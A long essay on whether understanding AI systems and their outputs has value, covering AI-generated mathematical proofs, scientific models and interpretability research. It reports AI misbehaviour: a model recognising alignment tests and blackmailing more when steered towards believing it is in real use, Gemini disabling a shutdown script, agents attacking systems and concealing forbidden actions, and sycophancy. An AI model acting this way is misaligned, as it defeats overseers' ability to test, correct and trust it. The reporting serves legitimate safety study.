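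Alpöge published no version for people to read, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He can describe the strategy, which adapts Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. But he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he released the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard has said no human fully understands it yet. Thurston had observed that specialists can often explain a new proof to one another in a few minutes of conversation.

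### What mathematicians still want

A proof that nobody understands can be very useful. Many theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they no longer need that assumption. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says one of OpenAI's October results spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, although he doubts that anyone understands the proof even now. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his remarks from the Financial Times, adds that the proof had not yet been checked.

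Other benefits do depend on understanding. Pasten told Scientific American that a correct and understood proof of the Riemann hypothesis would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he compares it to a Rosetta Stone. Mathematicians could use such a dictionary to carry methods from one branch into another and prove new theorems.

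But Claude or OpenAI's model might apply the methods to other problems even if no one understands them. If AI systems become better than people at finding new theorems, the practical reply to Thurston becomes an argument for leaving that work to them, and no longer gives people a reason to understand proofs. Anyone who still thinks people should study Alpöge's 17 million lines then needs a different reason.

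Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, says that mathematics was never simply about proving results, and that mathematicians build and understand structures largely as a way of understanding the universe. This is close to Grimm's idea that a mind which understands something reflects that thing's structure. Her point would apply even if people never proved another theorem themselves.

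Mathematicians have also lost things other than understanding, which makes their unhappiness harder to interpret. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wept when he read OpenAI's October release. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that the release solved 16 problems he had worked on for years. A clear explanation of all 16 would not have given him back the chance to solve them himself. Pritchard would call this the loss of an achievement. Maynard was excited about the Riemann proof but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from an AI, and making the proof easier to read wouldn't change that.

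To find out how much mathematicians value understanding itself, we could ask them to choose between two certified AI proofs of the same theorem, only one of which they could learn to follow. Neither would bring them credit, and AI systems could build on both equally well. It is hard to imagine many being indifferent. A preference for the proof they could follow would be better evidence than most preferences about tools, because a habit of worrying about breakdowns could hardly explain it. It would still be evidence about what mathematicians want, and as Bergström points out, people also want fame for its own sake.

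### Understanding a model and understanding what it predicts

When mathematicians understand a good proof, they also understand why the theorem is true, so understanding the tool is hard to separate from understanding its subject. In science, however, a researcher may learn little about the world from a model even if she understands it perfectly, and she may learn a good deal from one she can't explain.

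AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists had failed for half a century to predict this shape from the sequence of amino acids. If each link of a 100-link chain could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, yet many proteins fold into the right one within seconds. AlphaFold2 learnt from about 170,000 known structures to predict the final shape, but it doesn't describe how the chain folds into it.

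To explain this, Emily Sullivan would look first for "link uncertainty", as with melanoma, rather than blame AlphaFold2's opacity. Link uncertainty is her name for a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) describes her main example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In the model, imagined residents of two groups move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The neighbourhoods end up sharply divided even when everyone would have been content with a mixture. To learn from the model, we need evidence that real people choose their homes in this way, but we don't need to know how someone programmed it.

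But anyone who learns from Schelling's model already knows the rule that the residents follow, and only the programming is hidden. With a neural network, people don't know the rule.

Räz and Beisbart, in another 2022 paper, accept Sullivan's claim only in a weak sense. They think scientists can gain objectual understanding, meaning a better grasp of a whole subject, directly from an opaque network. Biologists who can look up the shape of almost any protein understand proteins better. But to explain why proteins fold as they do, Räz and Beisbart argue, scientists would have to understand how the network itself works, including which features it picks up and how it combines them.

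Boge and Mosig agree that the features matter but deny that scientists need to know what happens inside. They describe physicists who trained a network to pick out signals in data from particle collisions. Such a network hardly improved when researchers gave it extra quantities calculated from physical laws, but its performance collapsed when others removed the same kind of information from the data. The network had evidently been using that information all along, and the physicists found this out without learning how it stored or calculated anything.

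This seems a better account of how scientists can learn from networks than Sullivan's or Räz and Beisbart's, though finding out what a network has learnt will often mean looking inside it. Boge and Mosig accept that this is true in practice. They also want researchers to test any explanation they get this way as they would any other scientific explanation.

### Neuroscience

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that there is a trade-off between how accurately a model of the brain predicts and how well it helps people understand. To work out from a monkey's brain cells where its arm would move, scientists in the 1980s took the direction each cell responded to most, weighted it by how strongly the cell was firing, and added up the results. That method is easy to understand. A neural network from 2012 predicts better, but Chirimuuta thinks its equations, even if we could write them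 out, would be too complicated to give a scientist the same feel for what is going on.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she has confused how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps us understand the brain. They imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them. Alice's model gives each of the five its proper weight, but she can't keep it all in her head, so she leaves out the fifth. If the weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and every factor has the value 10, the right answer is 27. Alice, who half understands her model, gets 26, which is closer than the 20 Bob gets from a model he understands completely.

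Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the system better. That seems right, but only because she knows most of the weights. If she had a sealed box that printed 27, her prediction would be perfect, but she couldn't say what would happen if the third factor doubled until she tried it. So their example supports the modest claim that a partial understanding of an accurate model can be worth more than a complete understanding of a crude one.

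Their examples from actual research are more varied. In one, Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to hold items in memory, some with a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections and some without. The networks with the mechanism were more robust to losing connections, and their activity looked more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. The researchers learnt something about memory by comparing the two designs, without having to decipher the trained weights. This kind of case fits Sullivan's view.

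In other cases scientists do have to look inside. Crook and Kästner propose that researchers train a network on a task that animals perform, work out how it does the task, and then test whether a brain does it the same way. They admit that the middle step is the most doubtful. As evidence that it is possible, they cite an image-classifying network in which researchers found that more than 50,000 parameters for detecting curves carried out an algorithm they could describe in a few sentences.

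### Reasons to understand the network itself

If Sullivan is right, scientists can often leave a network unexplained and spend their time gathering evidence about the world. Räz and Beisbart give them a reason to study the network, but only as a means of understanding something else, such as how proteins fold. Crook and Kästner explicitly treat models as instruments, which scientists seldom study for their own sake. The AI company Goodfire also wants to understand trained models as a means to something else, since it hopes to find new science inside them.

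That hope depends on there being something inside worth finding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and his colleagues, who trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to work out the force of gravity, its predictions implied a different law for each set of data they examined. It had apparently learnt a patchwork of rules of thumb, so a complete explanation of the network would have described those rules and not Newton's law.

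Something similar could be true of AlphaFold2. Its predictions draw on related proteins from many species, because amino acids that change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape. Biologists who fully understood the network might therefore learn a lot about these evolutionary patterns but very little about how a protein folds in a cell.

The Transmitter's essay doubts that the public would pay for such understanding in any case. The two main American science funding agencies have a combined budget of over $50 billion, about 250 times that of the national arts endowment, and the essay takes this to show that society pays for results and not for the beauty of understanding. Most of the science budget goes to medical research, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people would pay for understanding alone. But it suggests that scientists who want to explain a network will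 usually have to promise something else as well.

They would find it hardest to justify explaining a network whose subject they already understand, such as one that predicts the lift of a wing. The explanation would probably teach engineers nothing new about air, so anyone who still wanted it would have to be interested in the network itself.

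## The reasons researchers give for understanding AI models

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have to justify their funding. In 2025 the head of an AI company, a Stanford linguist and a start-up that sells interpretability each published a defence of the work. Nearly all their reasons are practical, but each also seems, in a remark or two, to call for understanding regardless of what it leads to.

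### Amodei's list of risks

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argues that many of the dangers of AI arise because nobody can say exactly why a model does what it does. His co-founder Chris Olah likes to say that these systems are grown more than built.

Amodei worries most about models that deceive people or seek power. He says that studying a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to find deceit, much like trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Seeing a model's plans would give researchers better evidence, and might settle the dispute between people who find the arguments for this danger compelling and those who find them laughable. He also worries about misuse, because a model may know how to make a biological weapon and there are a huge number of ways to trick it into telling. Developers now discover each trick only by trial, but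 if they could look inside the model, they might be able to block them all.

These are practical reasons, and so are the others on his list. Companies avoid using AI where a few mistakes would be very harmful, or where the law requires an explanation, as with mortgages. Models that predict DNA and protein sequences find patterns that biologists struggle to interpret. Nobody can safely judge whether a model is sentient from what it reports about itself, since its developers might have accidentally trained it to pretend to be fine. This last reason is unusual in that the model itself might benefit, but it is still practical because people would look inside the model to find out how to treat it.

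Philosophers have worked out the safety argument in more detail. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that explanations of single outputs aren't enough, because people need to predict what a system will do with new inputs. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlighted the label would not have explained why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, where some units respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. An airport that used a similar system to scan for weapons would need to know this. Kästner and Crook call their complaint "a principled one", but they mean only that it isn't aimed at any particular method. They want to understand whole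 systems in order to make them safe.

### Whether people deserve to understand what they made

Amodei also calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented" in the history of technology. In a footnote he softens the claim, listing systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, such as economies, snowflakes and the developing brain. Few of these are tools, but yeast and lithium are closer precedents. Bakers and brewers used yeast for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed in the 1850s that living yeast causes fermentation, and psychiatrists still can't fully explain how lithium works.

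Amodei could reply that chemists know exactly what lithium is and are puzzled only by its effect on the patient, whereas with a neural network, people are puzzled by the thing they made. That is a real difference, but ignorance isn't bad just because it is new. Its novelty is mainly a practical reason to be careful.

Amodei comes closer to a principle in two other remarks. He says it is "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how AI systems work when they will be so autonomous and so central to the economy and national security. He ends the essay by saying that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform people's lives.

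The first remark depends on the risks. If nothing could go wrong, it is hard to see why the ignorance would be unacceptable, unless understanding important things is valuable in itself, which Amodei doesn't argue.

The second is more promising, since people can deserve things that don't make them safer. His sentence suggests two grounds for the claim, and one is that people made the models. But making something doesn't usually entitle anyone to an explanation of it. For example, nobody wronged bakers by not explaining to them how yeast works. Besides, most people helped make these models only by writing some of the text that companies trained them on.

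The better reason to understand the models is that they will change people's lives. Ana had a claim to an explanation because the bank judged her, and people who never chose to have their work and government reorganised around AI may have a similar claim. But much of what they are owed has nothing to do with the inside of a network. A translator who loses her job to a model can ask her employer why it replaced her, and a map of the model's internal concepts wouldn't explain the decision. That would change if models made such decisions themselves, with the autonomy Amodei expects. Any true reasons for a decision would then be inside the network, and interpretability might be the only way to give them to her.

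On this reading, Amodei's claim can be defended without appealing to the risks. But he doesn't give the argument it needs, and it applies only to models that make decisions about people.

### The target for 2027

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI models and has made interpretability central to its research. He says openly that the company will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries where customers value explanations. This commercial interest is a good reason to compare his hopes with what has happened since.

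Amodei was optimistic in 2025 because of two kinds of discovery. Anthropic's researchers had found combinations of units, which they call features, that correspond to ideas people can recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. They had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case they had found at most about 3%. They had also begun to trace how features combine. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

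He hoped these discoveries would lead to something like a medical scan that reveals a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and other weaknesses. He thought researchers would very likely have one within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In an early exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

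By December 2026 the deadline had not arrived, and the signs were mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's account from September 2026, describes hopes that rose after 2023 and had faded by 2025. Teams that mapped the same model reported different features. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Lie detectors and other applications based on these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

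Some newer results are more encouraging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, such as the unstated "Texas" in the question about Dallas. They ask colleagues to treat the result as preliminary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in even the largest models, and that about 90% of those he sampled in one language model have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything* that one OpenAI employee thought this might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while specialists reacted much more calmly. Mowshowitz considers the work important but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

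In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, but over the past year has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made this change by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* appeared. One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

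The change may bring the team closer to its 2027 goal of detecting problems, which never required a complete explanation of any model. It also shows how easily practical reasons can lead researchers away from full understanding. A laboratory that valued full understanding for its own sake would have had some reason to keep pursuing it. Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but it now sets most of its priorities based on safety.

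One of Amodei's practical predictions already looks doubtful. In 2025 he expected that decisive evidence of danger from autonomous AI would most likely come from interpretability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for now wanting to slow down. They are the speed at which AI is helping to build better AI, and an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. People could see that something had gone wrong in that incident without looking inside a network.

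### Is analysis overrated?

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the field's critics one at a time. He works on interpretability himself and wrote for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, so he had good reason to be generous to the field. But he is the most candid of the three about what it has failed to do.

Some critics say analysis is overrated because AI is a branch of engineering, where results count for more than understanding. A milder version is that, at this early stage, experimenting takes less effort than working out a theory, which is close to what LeCun told Rahimi. Potts replies that even people who think this should hope someone else is working on theory. He compares researchers who say they don't need theories to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics, or structural engineers who say they don't need models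 of wind shear (sharp changes in the wind over a short distance).

The history of both fields partly supports him. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump, about thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible. Epidemiologists can therefore do a lot without a theory of the cause, though genetics now lets them do more, such as comparing virus samples to work out who infected whom. Ignorance did more harm in bridge building. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind but had not foreseen that wind could keep the roadway twisting.

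Potts overstates his case when he says that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products. Even if he were right, epidemiologists would want genetics to help patients, and engineers would want models of the wind to build bridges. His comparisons therefore don't support wanting a theory of neural networks even if it never makes any network work better.

Potts gives counterexamples to other critics' claim that interpretability hasn't improved AI models. In the oldest, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a way to show which patterns in an image activate each part of a network. When they used it on the leading image classifier of the time, they saw that the first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. They also saw distortions in the second layer, which arose because the first sampled the image too coarsely. They therefore shrank the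 first layer's filters from 11 pixels across to 7, and moved them across the image 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. In a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the network's five best guesses then missed the right answer for 16.5% of images, down from 18.1%.

The example is still valid, although Zeiler and Fergus also widened some layers and combined six networks to reach their best result, 14.8%. They might have found the smaller filters by trial and error, but the pictures gave them a reason to try them.

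Potts is less convincing when he says that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He cites better ways of representing word order, which helped models handle much longer texts. Researchers did find these by studying the older methods carefully, but Potts counts any careful study of a model, however informal, as interpretability. By that standard, hardly any improvement could be a counterexample, and his claim doesn't answer critics who doubt the field's specialised methods.

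Potts finds it hardest to answer the complaint that interpretability isn't making AI safer. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to particular parts of the network. Potts admits that he still has no safety success to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely for now mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

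Lindsey's account suggests this day may be getting closer. The investigations at Anthropic are also nearer to what Potts lacked, though explaining an attack afterwards is less useful than warning of it beforehand.

Potts comes closest to a principled reason when he says he loves that the thrill of discovery often matters more in the field than practical applications. But to encourage discouraged colleagues, he lists subjects that people once thought irrelevant and the use that vindicated each, including the atomic bomb for theoretical physics and encryption for number theory. G. H. Hardy would have found this defense of number theory odd, since he was pleased in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for it.

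### Designing models and learning from them

*On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) is by Eric Ho, who runs Goodfire. The company's business depends on interpretability, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. It wants developers to be able to fix a model as programmers fix ordinary software, by finding the part that causes a fault and changing only that part. Ho compares interpretability to carefully pruning a bonsai, and present methods to letting a tree grow wild on powerful fertiliser. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of ChatGPT was "off" before its release. Ho thinks that with better tools they might have traced that impression to a cause.

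At the end of 2022, Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain, called for more science in interpretability research. Researchers were building tools largely by trial and error, and some of the tools gave the same explanations for an untrained network as for a trained one, so they can't have been explaining what the network had learnt. Kim wanted science and engineering to proceed together, as they do in drug development, where trials are essential but biology and genetics provide the principles.

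Kim gives the example of researchers in Tübingen who found that image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Someone who knows this will be more careful with an explanation that highlights an entire elephant, because the network may have responded to the elephant's skin and not to its outline. Although Kim wants people to study models as objects of scientific inquiry, which could be done out of curiosity alone, the benefits she describes are better tools and richer collaboration between people and machines.

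Goodfire seems to go further when it says that understanding models promises to be "a huge reward" in itself, though the reward it describes is mostly new science and its uses. For example, Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, may have learnt biological principles that people don't know, and researchers hope to extract them and design new proteins. Goodfire also says that not understanding the most important technology of our time is "deeply irresponsible", which implies a duty to understand it, whereas Amodei speaks of what people deserve. But irresponsibility usually means failing to take care. A driver who never has her brakes checked is irresponsible only because they might fail.

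Goodfire mentions in passing another discovery that makes a better case for valuing understanding in itself. Researchers found that some language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much as adding five hours to nine o'clock means turning the hand of a clock until it points to two. Nobody needs to know this to get sums right, because a pocket calculator is more reliable. But it is satisfying to learn, and it connects a strange machine with something familiar. It also describes a way of adding, not just the sums that happened to be in the training data. If understanding a network is ever valuable in itself, it is probably because of discoveries like this.

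### What a principled reason could justify

Funding for interpretability research is the easiest thing to justify on principle. Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. At $500,000 each, 150 people would cost $75 million a year, or 0.15% of the combined $50 billion budget of the two main American science agencies. Governments spend far more than that on astronomy, largely because people are curious about the universe.

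But someone funding research out of curiosity would choose different projects. Safety researchers have to study the most capable models because those can do the most harm. A curious researcher could spend years on an old model that nobody uses any more if its workings were interesting.

Delay is much harder to justify, and the following arguments are all about danger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

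Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a perfectly safe model could bring such a cure forward, patients would have a strong objection to waiting until researchers could explain the model, and few people would hold it back. Researchers could still study it ten years after its release, because a trained network stays the same unless someone changes it. The urgency in Amodei's title therefore comes almost entirely from his practical reasons. The exception is when models make decisions about people, who would have to live without knowing the reasons for those decisions until researchers found them.

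Amodei has one other argument for slowing down that isn't only about safety: society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time to deliberate. Like Arendt's argument, this supports public debate more than research into how networks work.

The wait could also be very long, and only a serious danger could justify stopping for that long. Anthropic has said that it probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to be sure that a model that seems aligned really is, and that solving the problem definitively could take many years.

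A principled reason could justify some loss of performance, but not much. According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses significant new algorithms before using them in training, to see how they would affect safety and people's ability to monitor its models. If it rejected one because the resulting model would be too hard to monitor, it might give up a good deal of capability, but the risk could justify that. If two designs were equally safe, the company could still reasonably choose the one that was easier to understand if it cost slightly more to run, but not if it also missed more cancers.

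Suppose developers have a test that identifies every dangerous model. Nobody can explain why it works, but everyone has good reason to trust it, and looking inside models no longer improves them or leads to new science. A company would then have no practical reason to keep its interpretability team. Someone who valued understanding for itself could accept the company closing the team, since universities could continue the work. But they would want the company to preserve its old models and training records and let outsiders study them.

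If people deserve to understand the systems that make decisions about them, a company that could explain its model's decisions but kept the explanations secret to stay ahead of competitors would not be giving them what they deserve, however safe the model was. Amodei's plan to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability fits all of his practical reasons, but it would be hard to reconcile with the last sentence of his essay if the advantage ever depended on keeping the explanations secret.

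## Google DeepMind's change of direction in interpretability, December 2025

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that it had stopped pursuing its long-held aim of a near-complete understanding of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by team leader Neel Nanda and his colleagues, explained why and encouraged others to do the same. The team had made a real choice between understanding and usefulness, which philosophers mostly discuss through imaginary cases. Replies appeared within days.

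### What the team gave up

The team's old aim was to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. Someone who has only a finished program can sometimes work out what each part does and rewrite it in a form people can read, and the team wanted to do the same with a network's weights. Nanda and colleagues say they always hoped this would eventually make AI safer, but in practice they mostly tried to get closer to a deep general understanding.

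The team was disappointed with progress in interpretability. A network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts overlap and are hard to separate. When researchers switch off one part to see what it contributes, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools along the way, and every extra word requires another run through the network. The team thinks one more researcher would usually do more good working on something other than full understanding, but it doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

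The team uses "good" to mean helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers choose an intermediate goal, called a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can study future models yet, so the researchers also choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models and which should track the goal. They try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

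One of their investigations shows how much simple methods can achieve. While working through some maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was told that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

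The researchers understood Gemini's behaviour in the ordinary sense, because they could explain why it disabled the script and predict what would happen if they changed the instructions. They did this without looking inside the network. The team had given up on fully explaining how a model works, but it still explained a good deal about why models do particular things.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network contains some fairly clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve its performance. Researchers have explained some of the clear structure and very little of the rest. If this picture is right, someone who values understanding for itself may have lost less than it seems. A few clear mechanisms could be worth knowing in the way the theory of lift is, while knowing thousands of unrelated rules of thumb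 would be more like knowing the number of blades of grass in Wrenn's garden.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it tested the model's alignment by putting it in situations where it could misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

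Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by means of a steering vector. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, describes how it works. Researchers give the model one prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user". They record the activations, which are the numbers that the units pass on, and subtract one list from the other:

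v = activations (test) − activations (real user)

They then subtract some multiple of v from the model's activations during the audit, which weakens whatever distinguishes a test from a real conversation and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a layer had only two units, with activations of (3, 1) for the first prompt and (1, 1) for the second. Then v would be (2, 0), and subtracting it once from audit activations of (4, 5) would give (2, 5).

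With the vector subtracted, Claude's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The true rate on these tests could be higher, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because the vector might have contained some concept connected with bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misconduct. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers must check for it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Because the tests are contrived, 8% is not an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves with ordinary users.

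Nanda and colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding was enough. In his talk, Nanda says that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless here, and that subtracting a difference between two prompts was sufficient. But the researchers did understand the most important fact, that the model passed the tests because it recognised them. Anyone who knew only the score might have believed that Claude was never misaligned. The audit is good evidence that a partial explanation can be enough, but it doesn't show that people can do without explanations altogether.

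A reader of the post asked why Anthropic didn't do the reverse and steer Claude towards treating every conversation as a test. If this didn't make the model less capable, the measured rate would stay at 0%. Most safety researchers would still be uneasy about relying on it, for the practical reason that nobody could say what the model would do if the steering stopped working.

### Sparse autoencoders

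Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method that many researchers hoped would make full explanations possible. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active units tells people little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the same activations with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its basic form it makes two calculations:

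features = ReLU(A × activations + b)

reconstruction = D × features + d

A and D are tables of weights, b and d are lists of numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first part is small when the features are enough to rebuild the original activations. The second part pushes most features to zero, and λ sets how strongly. In 2023, for example, Anthropic's researchers used 4,096 features to describe the activity of 512 units in a tiny language model. Many of these features each responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script.

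Researchers usually judged a sparse autoencoder by how few features it needed and how much worse the model performed when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Nanda's team found designs that improved these scores, but couldn't tell what the scores meant. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2024 with an autoencoder that used 16 million features to describe GPT-4's activations. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features might have captured nearly everything, or they might have missed much of what made GPT-4 better than earlier models.

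Nanda says he learnt little from the first half of 2024. His team then started asking what people could do with the features. Detectors built from a few readable features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar examples than an ordinary probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations, although the team had expected them to. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for removing particular knowledge from models. In 2025 the team published its negative results and put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

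Other researchers compared methods on many concepts in a benchmark called AxBench. One of its measures is the chance that a method scores a passage containing a concept higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse autoencoders averaged about 0.70. Using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is nearly what Lindsey's team did with Claude, gave about 0.94. *Methodological disaster zone* also lists a reply to AxBench which claims that sparse autoencoders can beat simple methods at steering, so the dispute isn't over.

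Two researchers supervised by the team were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up when they came across features that were active if a prompt mentioned a person or thing the model had learned facts about. Changing these features could lead the model to make up an answer where it would otherwise have declined to give one, or to decline to answer a simple question. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. Someone studying models out of curiosity would have less reason to be disappointed by that than an engineer would.

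### Satisfying work and important work

Nanda and colleagues warn that "being intellectually satisfying isn't the same as being important". They think interpretability researchers, including themselves, are too fond of elegant methods and can spend months on a puzzle without learning anything useful.

The Google DeepMind team still finds curiosity useful for generating ideas. They recommend that a curious researcher start with something likely to matter, such as how the latest models reason, and explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. After that, the researcher should look for a measurable task that confirms the discovery, and usually move on if there isn't one.

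In one project of this kind, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the simpler model it was made from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered a step. The simpler model could also reconsider, but its timing was poor. So the researchers had the simpler model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The experiment has no obvious use, but many people would be glad to have the explanation it confirmed.

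The Claude audit also began with curiosity, when someone on Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. It blackmailed more. Lindsey told DeepMind's researchers that he finds measurable tasks helpful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. Nanda and colleagues grant that this approach works for Lindsey's team, which has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, but they doubt it would work for most of their readers.

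The team uses "important" to mean important for making AGI go well. One can accept the warning and still believe that some understanding is worth having for itself. But the team treats curiosity as a means, and it tells people who also care about scientific beauty that researchers often get more done when they enjoy their work.

DeepMind's insistence on testing ideas is easier to reconcile with the principled case for understanding. Nanda and colleagues say that even someone whose goal is scientific understanding should check an explanation by using it to predict something. Anyone who values understanding has reason to agree, because people have felt that they understood a zip when they couldn't explain how it works.

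### Galileo and Darwin

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, gave the reply that comes closest to stating a principle. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen had learnt to grind fine glass into lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used such lenses to increase the magnification of the new Dutch spyglass from about three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian senators ships they couldn't yet see with the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

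Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar opportunity, because people have never before had a second example of intelligence to take apart. He says we should ask what thinking, belief and meaning are "even if there is no practical reason to answer these questions".

This reason for studying networks would hold even if every model were perfectly safe. But Bau mainly wants to understand thinking, and he uses the network as an instrument for studying it. If people could learn nothing about thinking in general from how a network worked, his argument would give them little reason to explain it. He also doesn't defend every kind of curiosity. When a reader objected that Galileo had been trying to settle a great dispute about the Earth's place in the universe, Bau agreed, revised his essay and said he wasn't recommending idle musing.

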